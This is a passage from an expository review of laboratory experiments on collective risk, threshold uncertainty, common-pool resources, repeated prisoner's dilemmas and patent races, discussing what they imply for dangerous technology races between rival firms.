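At a risk of 90%, the game is a six-player stag hunt. Everyone paying a fair share is a Nash equilibrium, and so is nobody paying, because one player's €40 can't reach the target alone. At 50%, the players gain nothing on average by reaching the target. At 10%, six players who care only about their own money would pay at most €24 between them, and they are right not to pay more, because reaching the target would cost the group more than the risk does. The ten failures at 10% are therefore not evidence that people cooperate badly.

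The five failures at 90% risk are harder to excuse. Those groups fell only a little short of the target, and failing that way leaves players with the least money. A group that collects €114 leaves its players with €21 each and still faces the 90% risk, so they keep €2.10 on average, about half of what they would have kept by paying nothing.

Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018) report in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* that payments in the 2008 experiment were below the fair rate until the end of the game. The groups that succeeded did so by paying more in the last rounds. Waiting for others therefore left a group less time to make up the shortfall.

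Some players paid even when the risk was low, though they would have made more money on average by keeping their €40. Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment, told the news agency IPS that this was a hopeful sign because it suggested people will gamble for the climate. The players may also have valued the advertisement or misjudged the odds.

A group that has paid its share in the early rounds has more reason to continue than it had to start, because the money already paid is gone either way. At a risk of 50%, paying and not paying are equally good at the start. But if all six players have paid their fair share for five rounds, each has €30 left. Paying their share in the remaining rounds leaves each with €20, while stopping leaves each with €15 on average.

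### Unequal wealth and announced intentions

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues had 240 students in Magdeburg play the game in groups of six, at a risk of 50%. A computer made every group's payments in the first three rounds. In half of the groups, it took €2 per round from each player. In the others, it took €4 per round from each of three "poor" players and nothing from three "rich" ones. Every group thus entered the fourth round with €36 in the account. The equal players had €34 left each, the rich had €40 and the poor had €28.

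With equal wealth, paying €2 in every remaining round would leave each player with €20, compared with an average of €17 if everyone stopped paying. With unequal wealth, the same payments would leave the rich with €26 instead of €20, but the poor would get €14 either way. The poor gain from reaching the target only if the rich pay more than the poor do. If the rich paid €3 per round and the poor €1, the rich would finish with €19 and the poor with €21.

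Half of the groups in each condition could also announce how much they planned to pay, once after the third round and again after the seventh. These announcements were not binding.

| Groups that reached the target | No announcements | Announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Five of ten groups succeeded, compared with one of ten in the 2008 experiment at the same risk. The three compulsory rounds may explain the difference, although the two experiments also used different students.

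The effect of inequality is uncertain, because a gap at least as large as five against two would turn up about one time in six even if inequality made no difference. The evidence for an effect of announcements is somewhat stronger. Across equal and unequal groups, 13 of 20 succeeded with announcements and 7 of 20 without. If announcements made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in 18.

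Players mostly kept their promises. After the second announcement, the equal groups promised €29.60 on average for the last three rounds and paid €30. The unequal groups promised €32.60 and paid €31.80. Unlike the cheats in the evolutionary models of voluntary agreements, a player who breaks a promise here may cause the whole group to lose everything, so one who believes the others will pay has little reason to cheat. Non-binding promises are much less useful in a prisoner's dilemma.

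In the unequal groups that succeeded, rich and poor players paid about the same over the whole game, roughly €20 each. In those that failed, the rich paid €12.83 and the poor €18.17. Rich players in failing groups already paid less in the first round they controlled, €2.06 compared with €3.17 in successful groups. Tavoni and colleagues call these early signals decisive, but they did not assign anyone to give early. A generous group would show the same pattern even if nobody took its early payments as a signal, and every euro paid early also brings the target closer.

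Asked afterwards whether the rich should have paid more, 90% of the poor agreed and 62% of the rich did.

### Who makes up the difference

In an experiment by Vicens and colleagues, every group reached the €120 target, including those whose players started with unequal amounts. The researchers recruited 324 visitors aged 11 to 73 at a fair in Barcelona and set the risk at 90%. In some groups all six players started with €40, while in others they started with €20, €30, €40, €40, €50 and €60. The groups paid more than the fair rate from the beginning and stopped once they had secured the target, the reverse of what happened in the 2008 experiment.

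It isn't clear why they did so much better. The pot paid for planting trees in a Barcelona forest instead of a newspaper advertisement, the players were not a student sample, and they decided quickly, in about eight seconds per round. Any of these differences could have mattered. The result makes it hard to assume that the 50% success rate from 2008 holds generally for people facing a 90% risk.

The poorest players, who started with €20, gave up 71% of their money. Those who started with €60 paid twice as much per round, but this was only 47% of their money. Paying was still in the poorest players' interest, because they finished with nearly €6, while a failure would have left them with €2 on average even if they had paid nothing.

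Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2023), in *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, asked people what they considered fair before the game began. They put 240 people online into groups of four, in which two players had £20 and two had £10, with a target of £30 and a 50% risk. Players had to give half of their wealth on average to reach the target. If everyone in a group had given what they considered fair, the group would have missed it.

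In the game itself, the poorer players again gave a larger share of their wealth, and this widened the gap between rich and poor most in the groups that succeeded. It made little difference whether participants had earned their starting money in an arithmetic task, had won it in a lottery, or did not know which of the two applied.

The experiments differ on who rescues a group. In Magdeburg it was the rich, and the poor would not contribute in their place. In the online groups, the poor contributed more than their proportional share. The rich may have paid in Magdeburg because all the players could see that the poor had already paid €12 each, which left a debt to settle. In all the experiments, somebody has to give more than they would like, and a group can fail while its members disagree, openly or silently, about who that should be.

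All of these players faced the same risk. Vicens and colleagues also describe an experiment by Burton-Chellew and colleagues in which both wealth and risk could vary. Cooperation fell when the rich were in less danger than the poor. A rich player who faces little risk weakens a group more than a rich player who faces the same risk as everyone else.

### Simple messages in small and large groups

Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, tested a much vaguer form of communication than announcing a sum. They put 351 students in Kunming, China, into groups of three, seven or eleven. The risk was 50%, and the target rose with the size of the group, so that a fair share was always two units per round. In about half of the groups, players could anonymously answer up to five yes-or-no questions between rounds. The others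 saw the answers, which covered whether players were optimistic about reaching the target, were satisfied so far and wanted more action.

| Players in the group | Success without messages | Success with messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | just over 50% | over 90% |
| 7 | over 30% | over 60% |
| 11 | about 10% | about 20% |

Nearly all of the larger groups fell behind in the first half of the game. Silent groups that went on to fail then seemed to give up, and their shortfall kept growing. Groups with messages always tried to catch up, and when they failed, it was usually by a small amount. The messages worked mainly by keeping willing players from getting discouraged, and had little effect on players who had been contributing almost nothing.

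The last question, asked late in the game, was whether players expected to lose their money if the group missed the target. They knew the chance was 50%, but 61% of the answers were yes. Wang and colleagues think some unwarranted fear may have helped. Only the groups with messages answered, so nobody can tell whether the groups without messages were less afraid.

For each of the larger sizes, there were only eight groups with messages and eight without, so the difference between 10% and 20% amounts to about one group. The overall pattern is more trustworthy, because two repetitions, one in northern China and one with volunteers from 33 countries, gave nearly the same success rates.

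The effect of group size agrees with the evolutionary models, in which players in larger groups are less willing to pay. But the students' average payment per person did not differ significantly between small and large groups, and chance could explain at least part of the result. If people on average pay slightly too little, a small group may still succeed because it happens to contain several generous players, while in a large group generous and stingy players tend to balance out.

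Suppose players pay 18 units each on average, with a standard deviation of 6, and a group needs an average of 20 to succeed. If the payments are independent and roughly normally distributed, about 28% of groups of three will succeed, 19% of groups of seven and 13% of groups of eleven. Larger groups succeed less often in this example even though their members are just as willing to pay.

### What a higher risk does to expectations

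Most of these games end within about an hour, which leaves little time for habits to form. Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, had 286 people play online once a day for 28 days, and reshuffled the groups of six every day. Each player received 100 points a day, and a group needed 300 points to be safe. The risk of losing the day's remaining points was 90% for 14 days and 60% for the other 14. Some players faced the high risk first, and others the low risk.

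A player who contributes a fair share of 50 points keeps 50. If nobody contributes, players keep an average of 10 points at the high risk and 40 at the low risk. Reaching the target is therefore worthwhile in both conditions, but much more so at the high risk.

Groups reached the target 75% of the time at the high risk and 48% of the time at the low risk. Average payments were 52 and 48 points, respectively. This four-point difference mattered so much because the 50 points that a group needs falls between the two averages.

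Szekely and colleagues were mainly interested in social norms. In their definition, people follow a norm because they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think they should. Every day the players stated what they expected others to pay and what they expected others to consider right. On some days they also said how much they would pay in four hypothetical situations.

| Average payment | Most others think you should pay less than 50 | Most others think you should pay at least 50 |
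|---|---|---|
| Most others pay less than 50 | 34 | 49 |
| Most others pay at least 50 | 44 | 52 |

Other players' opinions influenced people more than other players' behaviour did, even though opinions added no points to the account. On the final day, players had one chance to punish others, with no later rounds in which they could benefit from doing so. They punished those who had contributed less than 50 almost three times as severely as those who had contributed exactly 50.

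The norm was also stronger when the risk was high, scoring 0.80 compared with 0.72 when the risk was low. Players choosing at random would have scored 0.42. The score combines how much players agreed, how accurate their expectations were and how narrow a range of behaviour they accepted. Norms that formed under high risk also resisted erosion after the risk fell.

Danger therefore encourages restraint both by changing the payoffs and by making people surer of what others will do and approve of, which a player in a stag hunt needs to know. We can't tell from the experiment how much each effect matters, because a player may contribute more at a 90% risk simply from fear of losing the points.

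### When taking too much destroys the resource

In all of the games so far, a group is in danger unless it pays, whereas the players in a race are safe until somebody starts racing. Of these experiments, the one most like a race is older than the collective-risk dilemma and comes from research on common-pool resources, such as fisheries and groundwater, which many people use and anyone can overuse.

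*Probabilistic Destruction of Common-Pool Resources* (Walker and Gardner, 1992) builds on an investment game. In the basic version, as described in EconPort's *Investment Game*, each player divides tokens between a private account and a common one. The common account pays more than the private one when the group invests little in it, and less once the group invests too much. Players can therefore reduce each other's returns even without a disaster.

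Walker and Gardner added a risk of destruction to this game. The game could last up to 20 periods, but in each period the resource might be destroyed, which would end the game for everybody. The risk rose with the total amount the group took. In one version, it was zero as long as the group stayed within a safe zone.

In a smaller game with invented numbers, four players can each take 5 or 10 tokens in each of 20 periods. A total of 20 in a period carries no risk of losing the resource. Above 20, the percentage chance of losing it after that period equals the total, so it is 25% if one player takes 10 and 40% if all four do.

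Everyone takes 10 in the last period because there is no future to protect, and in the three periods before it because too little remains to be lost. With five periods to go, a player who expects restraint now and racing afterwards gets 26.8 tokens by taking 5 and 26.3 by taking 10, so restraint becomes an equilibrium. Restraint is also an equilibrium in all earlier periods. Players who hold back for 16 periods and then race earn about 102 tokens each.

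But racing from the start is also an equilibrium, and it is worth only 25. If the other three are racing, one player's restraint lowers the danger from 40% to 35%. That reduction isn't worth giving up 5 tokens, because the others' racing makes the future worth so little.

In Walker and Gardner's experiment, when the equilibrium carried a significant risk of destruction, every group destroyed the resource, and most did so quickly. *Time and Uncertainty in Resource Dilemmas* (Botelho, Dinar and colleagues, 2012) reports that the resource lasted a median of six periods out of 20. The version with a safe zone had an equilibrium that was completely safe and almost as profitable as possible, but the players did not settle on it.

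Muller and Vickers (1996), in *Communication in a Common Pool Resource Environment with Probabilistic Destruction*, repeated the experiment and got the same rapid destruction when players could not communicate. When groups could talk face to face, three of five stayed in the safe zone and the other two quickly destroyed the resource. The main difference between the groups that succeeded and those that failed was whether a leader emerged in the discussion. Five groups is a very small sample, but the direction of the effect matches the results from Magdeburg and Kunming.

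Other experiments had similar results. Botelho and colleagues review one by Osés-Eraso, Udina and Viladrich-Grau in which the stock shrank as players drew on it. Players exhausted it early whether it started out scarce or abundant. In another, by Herr, Gardner and Walker, taking more now made it more expensive to take anything later. Players could see this future cost but still raced harder than they did when the periods were not linked.

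### A danger that weakens as others take more

*The Opportunity Costs of Conservation with Deterministic and Probabilistic Degradation Externalities* (Blanco, Lopez and Walker, 2012) reports an experiment in which danger restrained people to some extent. Each player in a group of four could take up to 25 tokens from a shared fund of 100. A token left in the fund was worth 0.5 to every player, while a token taken was worth 0.6, 1 or 1.4 to the taker alone, depending on the condition. In one version, each token taken also added one percentage point to the chance that the rest of the fund would lose half its value.

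Each player gets 50 if nobody takes anything, and 15, 25 or 35, depending on the condition, if everyone takes the maximum. But without the added danger, taking is dominant in all three conditions, because a token is worth more than 0.5 to the player who takes it.

With the danger, taking one more token changes a player's expected payoff by

b − 0.75 + 0.005Z,

where b is the private value of a token and Z is the number of tokens the group takes. As Z rises, less of the fund remains to be protected, and the same percentage point of danger does less harm. Once the group takes more than 50 tokens, the danger makes a player more inclined to take than it would be without any danger. At b = 0.6 there are two equilibria, one in which nobody takes a token and one in which everybody takes 25. At the higher values, only the second remains. The logic resembles that of Conitzer's flammable house.

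Participants took less when private gains were smaller, and even less when the danger was added. The second reduction was too small to offset the expected damage, so the groups were worse off with the danger than without it. Participants made each decision without learning what the others had done, so they could not coordinate.

### How much carries over to a race

In both kinds of experiment a group can lose everything, but the sums are small. The most a player could lose in the 2008 game was €40 of the experimenters' money, and the average bonus in the online experiment of Malthouse and colleagues was £6.69. Somebody who would toss a coin for €40 might not toss one for everything they own. Larger stakes could therefore produce more restraint than these experiments found, particularly at a risk of 50%, where neither choice has a higher average payoff.

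Players can also survive a laboratory disaster and learn from it. Dreber told IPS that groups which failed could get better at reaching the target if they played again. Players in the experiment by Szekely and colleagues had that opportunity, since they received 100 new points every morning. Experience can also mislead players, because a group that misses the target at a risk of 60% still avoids the loss four times in ten. The 2008 experiment and others in which each person plays a single game are a better guide to a disaster that can happen only once, but their success rates also vary the most.

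The collective-risk dilemma makes coordination easier because everyone knows the target, whereas real-world players may not know where the danger begins. Tavoni and colleagues add that the sudden loss below €120 gives players an obvious sum to aim for, and expect free-riding to be worse when damage builds up gradually.

Above all, a player in these games who pays less than the others goes home with more money, but gets nothing extra for having the most. The 2008 game would change considerably if the player with the most money left won a prize B, shared equally in a tie and lost in a disaster. If all six pay their fair share, each gets 20 + B/6. A player who pays nothing while the others pay €20 each makes the group miss the target, and gets (1 − r)(40 + B) on average.

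At a risk of 50%, any prize now makes it better to pay nothing, and at 60%, a prize of more than about €17 does. At 90%, no prize is large enough, because a player who pursues it alone has a one in ten chance of collecting it, while a player who shares it with five others gets a sixth of it. The threshold is a risk of five in six, below which a large enough prize will stop a group from cooperating when it otherwise would have. The commons experiments are closer to a race because players compete for the same resource, but they too divide the gains among everyone who takes part.

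## Experiments on uncertainty about where the danger begins

Players in a standard collective-risk dilemma know exactly how much their group has to pay to avoid disaster. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that knowing this threshold can make restraint much easier, because it can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, and the players mainly have to settle on it. If the threshold is unknown, the game usually remains a prisoner's dilemma.

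Suppose ten players will each lose 15 unless the group buys enough units of safety, and each unit costs its buyer 1. If everyone knows that 50 units are enough, each can buy five. A player who expects the other nine to buy 45 can then spend 5 to avoid losing 15. Buying even one unit less would bring on the disaster, so each player's share is decisive. (If nobody else buys anything, one player's five units are wasted, so universal refusal is an equilibrium too.)

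If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 units, each unit lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. On average, that saves the buyer 0.15 and the whole group 1.5. Since a unit costs 1, the group should buy all 100, which leaves each player 10 poorer instead of 15. But a player who buys a unit spends 1 to save 0.15, so no player gains by buying any, whatever the others do.

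Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. If the loss could be anything from 10 to 20, a player who considers only the average treats it as 15. As long as the threshold is known, each player's share still decides whether the group avoids the loss.

### Poker chips and promises

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this argument on 400 students in Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips, the first ten for €0.10 each and the rest for €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15.

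In the simplest condition, the group needed 150 chips. In the others, after everyone had paid, a spinning wheel set the loss (between €10 and €20), the threshold (between 100 and 200 chips), or both. Before buying, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither announcement was binding. The table gives group averages.

| What was uncertain | Chips proposed | Chips pledged | Chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
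|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

The two groups that failed with a known threshold each had one member who bought far fewer chips than promised. Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, only four bought enough to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and even they faced a risk of at least 80%.

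These groups gave up a lot of money. If all ten students had bought all their chips, each would have gone home with €30, including €20 that nobody could spend on chips. If nobody had bought any, each would have had €16.

Uncertainty also changed how the students used their announcements. With a known threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. With an uncertain threshold, only 18% did, or 25% if the loss was uncertain too. These students proposed higher totals and then bought about half as many chips. They said afterwards that they had used their proposals to motivate others and that a target below 200 seemed more credible than 200, which would have been best for the group.

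Groups still contributed more when the threshold was uncertain than when there was none. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg report on groups that played the same game without the €15 loss. These groups bought 49 chips on average, compared with 77 for groups facing an uncertain threshold, although a self-interested player would buy none in either case. The extra chips paid everyone a little, but they seldom reduced the risk of the loss, because the total usually stayed below 100, the lowest possible threshold.

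### How much uncertainty is too much

If uncertainty weakens restraint by making each unit less decisive, a little uncertainty should do no harm. When the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of w chips, one chip lowers the risk by 1/w. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer, so buying it is worthwhile if 15/w is at least 0.95. Restraint should therefore survive as long as the range is no wider than

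15/0.95 = 15.8 chips.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this dividing line with five ranges, all centred on 150.

| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
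| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the third row, every group bought fewer than 140 chips, so the loss was certain. Cooperation collapsed between widths of 10 and 20, as the theory predicts, though students became less likely to keep their pledges each time the range widened. The figures for 150 and for 100 to 200 match those in the other two papers and apparently come from the same groups, so the three papers are not independent tests.

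The same reasoning corrects an alarming figure in Barrett's theoretical paper. In one of his examples, 20 countries must together contribute 600 units to avoid a disaster, and each further unit costs a country more than the last. If they know this threshold, avoiding the disaster is worthwhile for the group when the disaster would cause a loss of at least 50 per country, and each country will do its share when the loss is at least 421. If the threshold could be anywhere from 590 to 610, the loss that makes avoiding the disaster worthwhile for the group rises only to 55, but Barrett puts the loss needed for each country to do its share at 8,703.

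That figure is too high. When the countries do enough to be safe, the last unit costs a country 29.5 more than it returns in other benefits and removes a twentieth of the risk, so a loss of 20 × 29.5 = 590 is enough. Barrett's condition multiplies the required loss by the number of countries, but his formula for a single country's payoff does not justify this. With a range from 550 to 650, the required loss is 3,150 instead of his 9,923. Wide uncertainty is still very damaging, but narrow uncertainty is much less damaging than his figures imply.

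### A similar experiment with a different result

Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, had 580 students in Vienna play variants of the poker-chip game. In half of the conditions, only the group's total counted. Depending on the condition, it had to reach 150 tokens, an unknown number between 140 and 160, or an unknown number between 100 and 200. Uncertainty did not significantly affect contributions or success, and the students largely kept their pledges.

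Carlsson and colleagues cannot fully explain the contrast. The students in Magdeburg had played five practice rounds in changing groups, so they may have learned that others break their promises, while those in Vienna got no feedback before the round that mattered. Carlsson and colleagues doubt that this detail should make so much difference, and add that the earlier results would be very fragile if it did.

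An expensive token also cost €0.50 instead of €1, which raises the dividing line to about 33 tokens. The lower price could explain why a range of 20 did no harm, but it can't explain the same result for a range of 100.

In the other conditions, every member had to reach the threshold, which was either exactly 15 tokens or an unknown number between 14 and 16 or between 10 and 20. This resembles a race in which the least careful team determines the danger. Groups that could make pledges coordinated very well when they knew the threshold but were almost certain to fail when they did not.

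Barrett's reasoning would suggest the opposite pattern. When the group's total counts, a single token hardly changes the risk, so wide uncertainty should do great harm. When each player must reach a threshold between 10 and 20 tokens, a player who gives 19 while the others give 20 raises the risk by about nine percentage points. That player loses €1.36 on average and saves only €0.45, so giving 20 each is an equilibrium. But each player must trust nine others to give everything, because a single low contribution makes the rest useless, and fear of what others will do can prevent restraint even where self-interest would support it.

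### When nobody knows the odds

The players in these games knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. When people don't know the odds, economists call this ambiguity. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) added ambiguity to the ten-round collective-risk game. In the experiment, 300 students played in groups of six, with €40 each. If a group missed the threshold, its players lost 90% of their remaining money for certain.

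The threshold was either fixed at €120 or a multiple of €20 between €0 and €240 that a participant determined by drawing a ball from a bag after the game. To create ambiguity, the experimenters had one student go to another room and distribute 50 balls over the possible thresholds without knowing what the balls were for. In a milder version, the players knew what most of the balls in the bag were, but each of the 12 students in the room had secretly chosen one more.

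| What the players knew | Average group payment | Groups that paid at least €120 |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold was €120 | €121 | 10 of 10 |
| All thresholds were equally likely | €101 | 2 of 10 |
| Middle thresholds were likelier | €99 | 2 of 10 |
| Most of the balls, but not all | €84 | 1 of 10 |
| Only the possible thresholds | €83 | 0 of 10 |

The drop from €121 to €101 need not mean that cooperation failed. If all thresholds are equally likely, a total of €100 gives the group its highest average payoff, even though it leaves a 54% chance of disaster. Beyond €100, players have so little money left to protect that more safety isn't worth the price. In the poker-chip game, complete safety was best for the group, so the low payments there are better evidence of a dilemma.

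The further drop to about €83 suggests that unknown odds do additional harm. But with only ten groups in each condition, chance could explain the difference in any single comparison between known and unknown odds.

Groups in every condition proposed about €120 at the start. Of the 40 groups with an uncertain threshold, only one paid what it had proposed. Where players knew only the possible thresholds, the least generous group paid €6 in the first round and €26 overall, while the most generous paid €14 in the first round and €118 overall. Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that players who don't know the target look to each other for guidance, so early payments and equal shares become more important. The experimenters did not control the early payments, however, so generous groups may simply have stayed generous.

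### An unknown deadline

A group may know how much it must contribute but not how long it has. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, asked groups of six students in Brussels to collect 120 units in a game that lasted ten rounds on average. In one condition, the game always lasted ten rounds. In another, it had a one-in-three chance of ending after round 8 and after each later round. In the most uncertain condition, the chance was one in five, starting after round 6.

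With a known deadline, a group can pay 12 units per round and finish on time. At the same pace, it would miss the deadline 56% of the time in the second condition and 59% in the third.

Players paid earlier the less certain the deadline was. About two thirds of the groups succeeded with a known deadline. The success rate was similar under mild uncertainty and lower under high uncertainty, though each condition had only 12 to 15 groups. Players' total payments were also more unequal under uncertainty. In successful groups with an uncertain deadline, players tended to give more after the others had given more, but not in those with a known deadline.

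An uncertain deadline encourages early restraint because waiting becomes dangerous. An uncertain threshold gives players no comparable reason to hurry.

### Warnings halfway through

If a narrow range of possible thresholds makes restraint possible, better information might help a group that started with a wide one. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people in Western Australia. They used the same ten-round game as Dannenberg and colleagues and gave each player $40. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the range was narrower.

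| Threshold | Average group payment | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The narrow warning clearly raised payments in the second half of the game. Its effect on the probability of avoiding disaster is less certain, because with ten groups in each condition, the rise from 42% to 61% could be due to chance. The wide warning had no significant effect on payments or on the probability of avoiding disaster.

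Even after the narrow warning, only two of ten groups paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe. Paying it would have cost each player $22 and left each with a certain $18. A group that stopped at $120 left its players with $20 each and a 50% chance of losing most of it, for an average of $11. But a player who contributed the last dollar before $132 would gain only about 68 cents from the reduced risk. Self-interested players would stop at a group total of about $125, which is very close to what the groups paid.

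Groups' proposals, pledges and payments were close to one another when the threshold was known or the warning gave a narrow range for it. Otherwise, groups pledged less than they had proposed and paid less than they had pledged.

Hurlstone and colleagues note that uncertainty was less harmful here than in the poker-chip game, where groups had almost no chance of avoiding the loss when the range was widest. This may be because the ranges start at different points. When the range starts at $0, every dollar contributed reduces the risk of the loss, whereas the first 100 chips in the poker-chip game did not reduce it at all.

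A warning can also reveal that the danger is closer than anyone thought. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play in groups of five, with 40 tokens per person. Some groups were first told that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155.

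Both warnings led groups to pay more than groups that kept the original range, but not significantly more than groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the beginning. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that such warnings may help players avoid the threshold they first expected but not the nearer one.

Lack of time is part of the problem, because a precise warning is useful only if players can still slow down enough when it comes. A group could contribute at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so one that had contributed 50 by the time of the warning could no longer be sure of reaching even the narrower new range.

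This experiment also shows that uncertainty is not always harmful. Groups that knew only that the threshold was between 50 and 150 paid about as much as groups that knew it was 100. Uncertainty reduced payments only when the average threshold was 150, which required players to give up three quarters of their tokens.

### What this implies for a race

The example of the ten players also works in reverse. Suppose each player can take up to ten steps forward and earns 1 for each, but everyone loses 15 if the group's total passes a limit. If the limit is 50 and each player has taken five steps, a player who takes another gains 1 and loses 15, so everyone stops. If the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, a player who takes a step gains 1 and loses only 0.15 on average, while the group as a whole loses 1.5. All ten players then take every step and end up with −5 each, compared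 with 0 if nobody had moved.

On this reasoning, finding out where the danger begins may encourage restraint more than finding out how bad the disaster would be. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, can keep pace with safety only because they know how far it has advanced. Barrett jokes that the problem could be solved by a machine certain to cause a catastrophe once greenhouse gases reached a specified concentration. An agreed limit backed by penalties is a less drastic substitute, since players can know exactly where it lies even if they don't know where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which used trade restrictions to protect the ozone layer.

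Experiments give mixed support for applying this to races, even apart from the results in Vienna. In almost all of these games, players again pay for safety instead of creating the danger. Dannenberg and colleagues cite several experiments in which people took more from a shared resource when they were less sure how large it was. But in a fishing game analysed by Rocha and colleagues (2019), people fished less when they faced a threshold, a risk or uncertainty. The analysis didn't distinguish between fish caught before and after crossing a threshold, so it doesn't show how well players avoided the danger.

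The size of the loss also matters. If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would have moved from 15.8 chips to 158, and the range from 100 to 200 would no longer have been too wide. A player who could lose everything might therefore hold back despite great uncertainty, unless the prize for racing was equally large, but experiments with ordinary stakes cannot test this.

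The experimenters also gave every player in a group the same information about the threshold. But racers may disagree about where the danger begins, and one optimist can be enough to cause a disaster. If nine of the ten players in the race above correctly believe that the limit is 50 but the tenth believes it is 80, the tenth will keep going after the others have stopped and take the group past the limit.

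## Race experiments with people and with language models

Players in the threshold games paid towards a common target and had no single opponent to beat. But a racer watches one or a few rivals and can respond to their moves. Economists have mainly used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study how people treat such rivals.

### How people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, reanalysed 15 laboratory studies with 2,415 participants. In most of them, the game had a fixed, known chance of continuing after each round, which serves as the discount factor δ. When one game ended, participants started another, so they could learn from experience.

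Dal Bó and Fréchette used these data to estimate how many people cooperate in the first round of a game. The figures below are for payoffs equivalent to T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

In their first game, people hardly react to the chance of meeting again. With practice, they cooperate much more when the game will probably go on than when it will probably end soon.

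A trigger strategy can sustain mutual cooperation in equilibrium if δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P). Where the experiments met this condition, only 49% of people cooperated at the start of their seventh game, though this was higher than the 14% who did so where the condition was not met.

One reason is that the condition leaves out S, the payoff for cooperating alone. It assumes a rival who is sure to follow the trigger strategy. A player who thinks the rival is equally likely to defect in every round does better to cooperate only if

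δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

In the earlier example with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, this raises the minimum δ from 0.5 to 0.6. At δ = 0.5, a player must be 100% confident that its rival will follow the trigger strategy. The required confidence falls to 20% at δ = 0.75 and 6% at δ = 0.9.

This required confidence predicts behaviour better than whether cooperation is an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that when it is above one half, people cooperate about as rarely as in a game they play once. Cooperation becomes common only when the required confidence is low. In two experiments where cooperation was an equilibrium, 86% cooperated when players needed to be only about 5% confident, and at most 5% cooperated when they needed to be 80% confident.

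These results all describe people who have had practice. For a disaster that can happen only once, the better guide is the first column of the table, where about half of the players cooperate however likely the game is to continue. This suggests that beginners are not especially quick to defect, but that the prospect of retaliation does little to restrain them.

### Patent races in the laboratory

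In a 2002 laboratory experiment, Zizzo tested Harris and Vickers's patent-race theory, in which leaders work harder than followers. Zizzo's paper, *Racing with Uncertainty*, reports little support for the theory. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not too far behind, and followers did not drop out as the gap widened. Players who were level invested more near the end, as the theory predicts, but this may have been part of a general tendency to invest more as a race went on.

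The results of a more recent experiment were closer to the theory. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), some players started ahead, some behind and some level. Players put in the most effort when level, less when ahead and the least when behind. Practice mattered here too, as their behaviour moved closer to the equilibrium in the second half of the sessions.

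Followers in these experiments could catch up only by spending more money, because they had no dangerous shortcut.

### A race with a dangerous shortcut

In Fernández Domingos and Han's online experiment, two people played companies competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each chose between options labelled SAFE and UNSAFE without knowing the other's choice. The safe option (restraint) moved a player forward by 1 step and the unsafe option (racing) by 1.5 steps. Players also earned a few points each round. The table gives the payoff of the player on the left.

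| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrains | 1 | 0.6 |
| Races | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. It had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so its expected length was nine rounds. When it ended, the player who had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2. If the players were tied, each got 50 points.

Racing also built up a private risk. A winner who had raced in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all its points, depending on the condition. A winner who had raced in half of the rounds faced half that risk. Players who tied faced the same risk as winners, but losers kept what they had earned, however often they had raced. Everyone could see both players' past moves, progress and accumulated risk.

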